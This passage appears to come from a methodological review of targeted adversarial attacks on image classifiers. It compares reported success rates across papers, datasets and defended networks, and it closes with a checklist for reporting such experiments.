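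It is unknown whether AI-GAN's attempts include the true class as a target, but the effect on its success rate is limited. If a tenth of the targets were the true class and all of those attempts succeeded, its rate for wrong classes would be (95.39 − 10)/90, or 94.9%, and its lead over AdvGAN would shrink from 0.7 points to 0.2. If Xiao and colleagues tested on 1,000 images, chance alone would typically move AdvGAN's rate by about 0.7 points. The two papers give no good reason to rank one generator above the other on ResNet-32.

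The difference between networks is the only one that calculation can't correct for. Carlini and Wagner's 100% success rate can't be compared with either generator's rate because their classifier has a different design and much lower accuracy. Bhagoji's result is a better comparison for AdvGAN because both papers used a 32-layer ResNet with 92.4% accuracy and a limit of 8/255. His group's iterative attack made the network predict the randomly chosen target class every time, which suggests that AdvGAN's failures come from the generator and not from images for which the target is impossible to reach within the limit.

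Some results can't go in such a table. Jiang and colleagues report the accuracy that remains after an attack, such as 10.27% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after the fast gradient sign method. The network mislabeled the other 89.73% of images, but it misclassified about 15% of images before the attack, and the figure doesn't separate images labeled as the target class from those given other wrong labels.

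### Defended networks

Success rates on defended networks are far from 100%, which should make differences between attacks easier to see, but they also vary more between papers. Xiao's group and Bai's group both tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 trained on PGD examples, using adversarial images made against the undefended network.

| Attack | Rate in the AdvGAN paper | Rate in *AI-GAN* |
| --- | --- | --- |
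| Fast gradient sign | 22.8% | 1.98% |
| Carlini and Wagner's | 21.4% | 0.02% |
| AdvGAN | 29.47% | 9.30% |

The attacks, dataset and type of defence have the same names in both columns, but the rates differ by a factor of three or more. The rates vary more between the papers than between attacks within the AdvGAN paper. Separately trained defences, different targets and different denominators could all contribute, but neither paper includes enough detail to tell which matters most.

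Attacks on defended networks can also be hard to compare, because their success rates may all be low and close together. On a public MNIST challenge with a defended network and a perturbation limit of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues list untargeted success rates of 11.21% for the leading attack, 11.16% for MarginAttack and 10.38% for PGD with cross-entropy. AdvGAN lowered the same network's accuracy to 88.93%, a success rate of 11.07%.

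An attack that works on one defence may do badly on another. These are local optimality scores from AttackBench for L-infinity attacks on its five CIFAR-10 networks:

| Implementation | Undefended | Certified defence | Trained to resist unseen attacks | Hidden gradients | Adversarial training with augmented data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted Auto-PGD (original) | 99.5% | 97.6% | 96.2% | 94.7% | 99.8% |
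| FAB (AdvLib) | 97.7% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 0.6% | 98.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's (AdvLib) | 61.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 81.4% | 94.9% |
| Fast gradient sign (Foolbox) | 56.2% | 84.1% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 60.3% |

Targeted Auto-PGD did well on every network. FAB was nearly as good on four networks but almost useless on the one with masked gradients, where it reached a 99.9% success rate only by making very large changes to the images. Carlini and Wagner's attack did similarly badly on another network, despite a 100% success rate. An attack's good result on one defended network is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

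A low success rate may also mean the attack is faulty. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues note that many defences appeared robust only because they made gradient-based attacks fail, and more rigorous tests later broke them. A black-box attack is a useful check for this problem.

RobustBench, the public ranking of defended networks, makes results easier to compare by supplying trained weights, so two groups can attack the same network instead of separately trained networks of the same design. Melis and colleagues used RobustBench networks to test several defences under standard conditions. Cinà and colleagues took their undefended CIFAR-10 network and all four of their ImageNet networks from RobustBench.

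RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to about 74%, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The network misclassified only about 26% of images, including those it got wrong without an attack, even though AutoAttack accepts any wrong label. An attack aimed at one random target class would succeed even less often. Success rates for targeted attacks can therefore differ much more on such a network than on an undefended ResNet-32.

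### Larger images

Strong attacks still outperform weaker ones on larger images, where the weaker ones can fail completely. Carlini and Wagner tested the same attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a random target for each image, and measured the average L-infinity change over successful attempts.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |
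| Iterative gradient sign | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Fast gradient sign | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |

The single-step method looks moderately effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and nearly useless on ImageNet. The number of classes may matter as much as the size of the images, because a large, crude step is unlikely to produce one particular class out of 1,000. The changes needed by the two stronger attacks differ in size by less than 10% on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet the iterative method needs changes about two thirds larger than the other attack does.

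Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing distances between networks, because an ImageNet photograph has 114 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. Their L0 attack changed 410 pixels for a random ImageNet target and 16 on MNIST, but that is 0.5% of the photograph and 2% of the digit. The L2 distance of 0.96 on ImageNet is almost three times the 0.33 on CIFAR-10, yet it amounts to about 0.5 grey levels per value instead of 1.5. The 2026 study of image size adds that a chosen target usually requires less extra distortion in larger images.

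Generators can also do well on large images. Xiao and colleagues used AdvGAN to attack Inception v3 on 100 photographs, with random targets and a limit of 0.01, and every attack succeeded. On ResNet-32, AdvGAN succeeded 94.7% of the time, even though the limit was more than three times as large. But the Inception v3 test was probably easy, because Carlini and Wagner's average change for a random target on the same type of network was only 0.006. Also, 100 successes out of 100 are compatible with a true success rate of 97%.

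In AttackBench, the leading attacks for the L0, L2 and L-infinity distances were the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the order of lower-ranked attacks was less stable. VFGA, a fast L0 attack, succeeded on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images and only 63.6% of ImageNet images. A small dataset therefore seems to be enough to identify the best attacks, but not to predict how a fast or approximate attack will perform at a larger scale.

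### The case for small benchmarks

The strongest argument for using MNIST and CIFAR-10 is that attacks on them run fast enough for researchers to test everything. Zhang and colleagues timed a shortened version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with five values of c and 200 steps, on one GPU. It took 9 seconds for 200 MNIST images, 169 seconds for 200 CIFAR-10 images and 872 seconds for 100 ImageNet images.

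At those speeds, running a targeted attack on every MNIST test image for each of its nine wrong classes would take a little over an hour, and the same test on CIFAR-10 would take about 21 hours. Attacking ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with 999 wrong classes each, would take nearly 14 years. The timed attacks were untargeted, but a targeted step takes about as long. Researchers therefore have to sample the targets on ImageNet, and the hardest of 100 sampled classes is usually easier to reach than the hardest of all 999.

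Experiments on small benchmarks are also easy to repeat. The networks train quickly, the test sets are fixed, and "the first 1,000 test images" fully specifies a sample. If a paper reports results for all 90 source and target pairs, readers can recalculate the success rate for whatever target rule another paper used. People can also easily check whether altered digits have changed class.

One argument against the standard tests is that they have become too easy and that their peculiarities can be mistaken for general facts. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and the usual limit on perturbation size is large enough to turn some digits into others. A chosen target class is also much easier to reach when there are ten classes than when there are a thousand. Success only on undefended LeNet-5 and ResNet-32 networks at the usual limits therefore shows very little about an attack.

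Replacing MNIST and CIFAR-10 with more realistic problems can make results harder to evaluate. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), Rando and colleagues argue that progress has been slow even on the simple problem of small changes to images, partly because of poor evaluations. They think research on large language models is in a worse position because its problems are less clearly defined and harder to evaluate. With small images, researchers can at least define success exactly and measure it. These datasets are probably best used for a first test with strict limits and hard targets, followed by tests on defended networks and larger images.

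### A reporting checklist

A paper on targeted attacks should give readers:

- **Network:** the layers, the number of weights, the clean accuracy, any defence and a link to the trained weights
- **Images:** which ones, how many, and whether they include misclassified images
- **Targets:** the rule for choosing them, whether the true class is allowed, and the success rate for each pair of source and target class
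- **Limit:** the distance measure, the pixel scale, and whether rounding comes before the check
- **Success:** the exact test, with the number of successes and attempts as well as the percentage
- **Distance:** the success rate at several limits, including some at which the attack often fails
- **Code:** the library and version, the loss, the steps, the random starts and the batch size
- **Compute:** forward and backward passes or queries per image, including failed attempts, plus any time spent training a generator
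- **Defences:** whether the attacker had access to the defended network or only to an undefended copy
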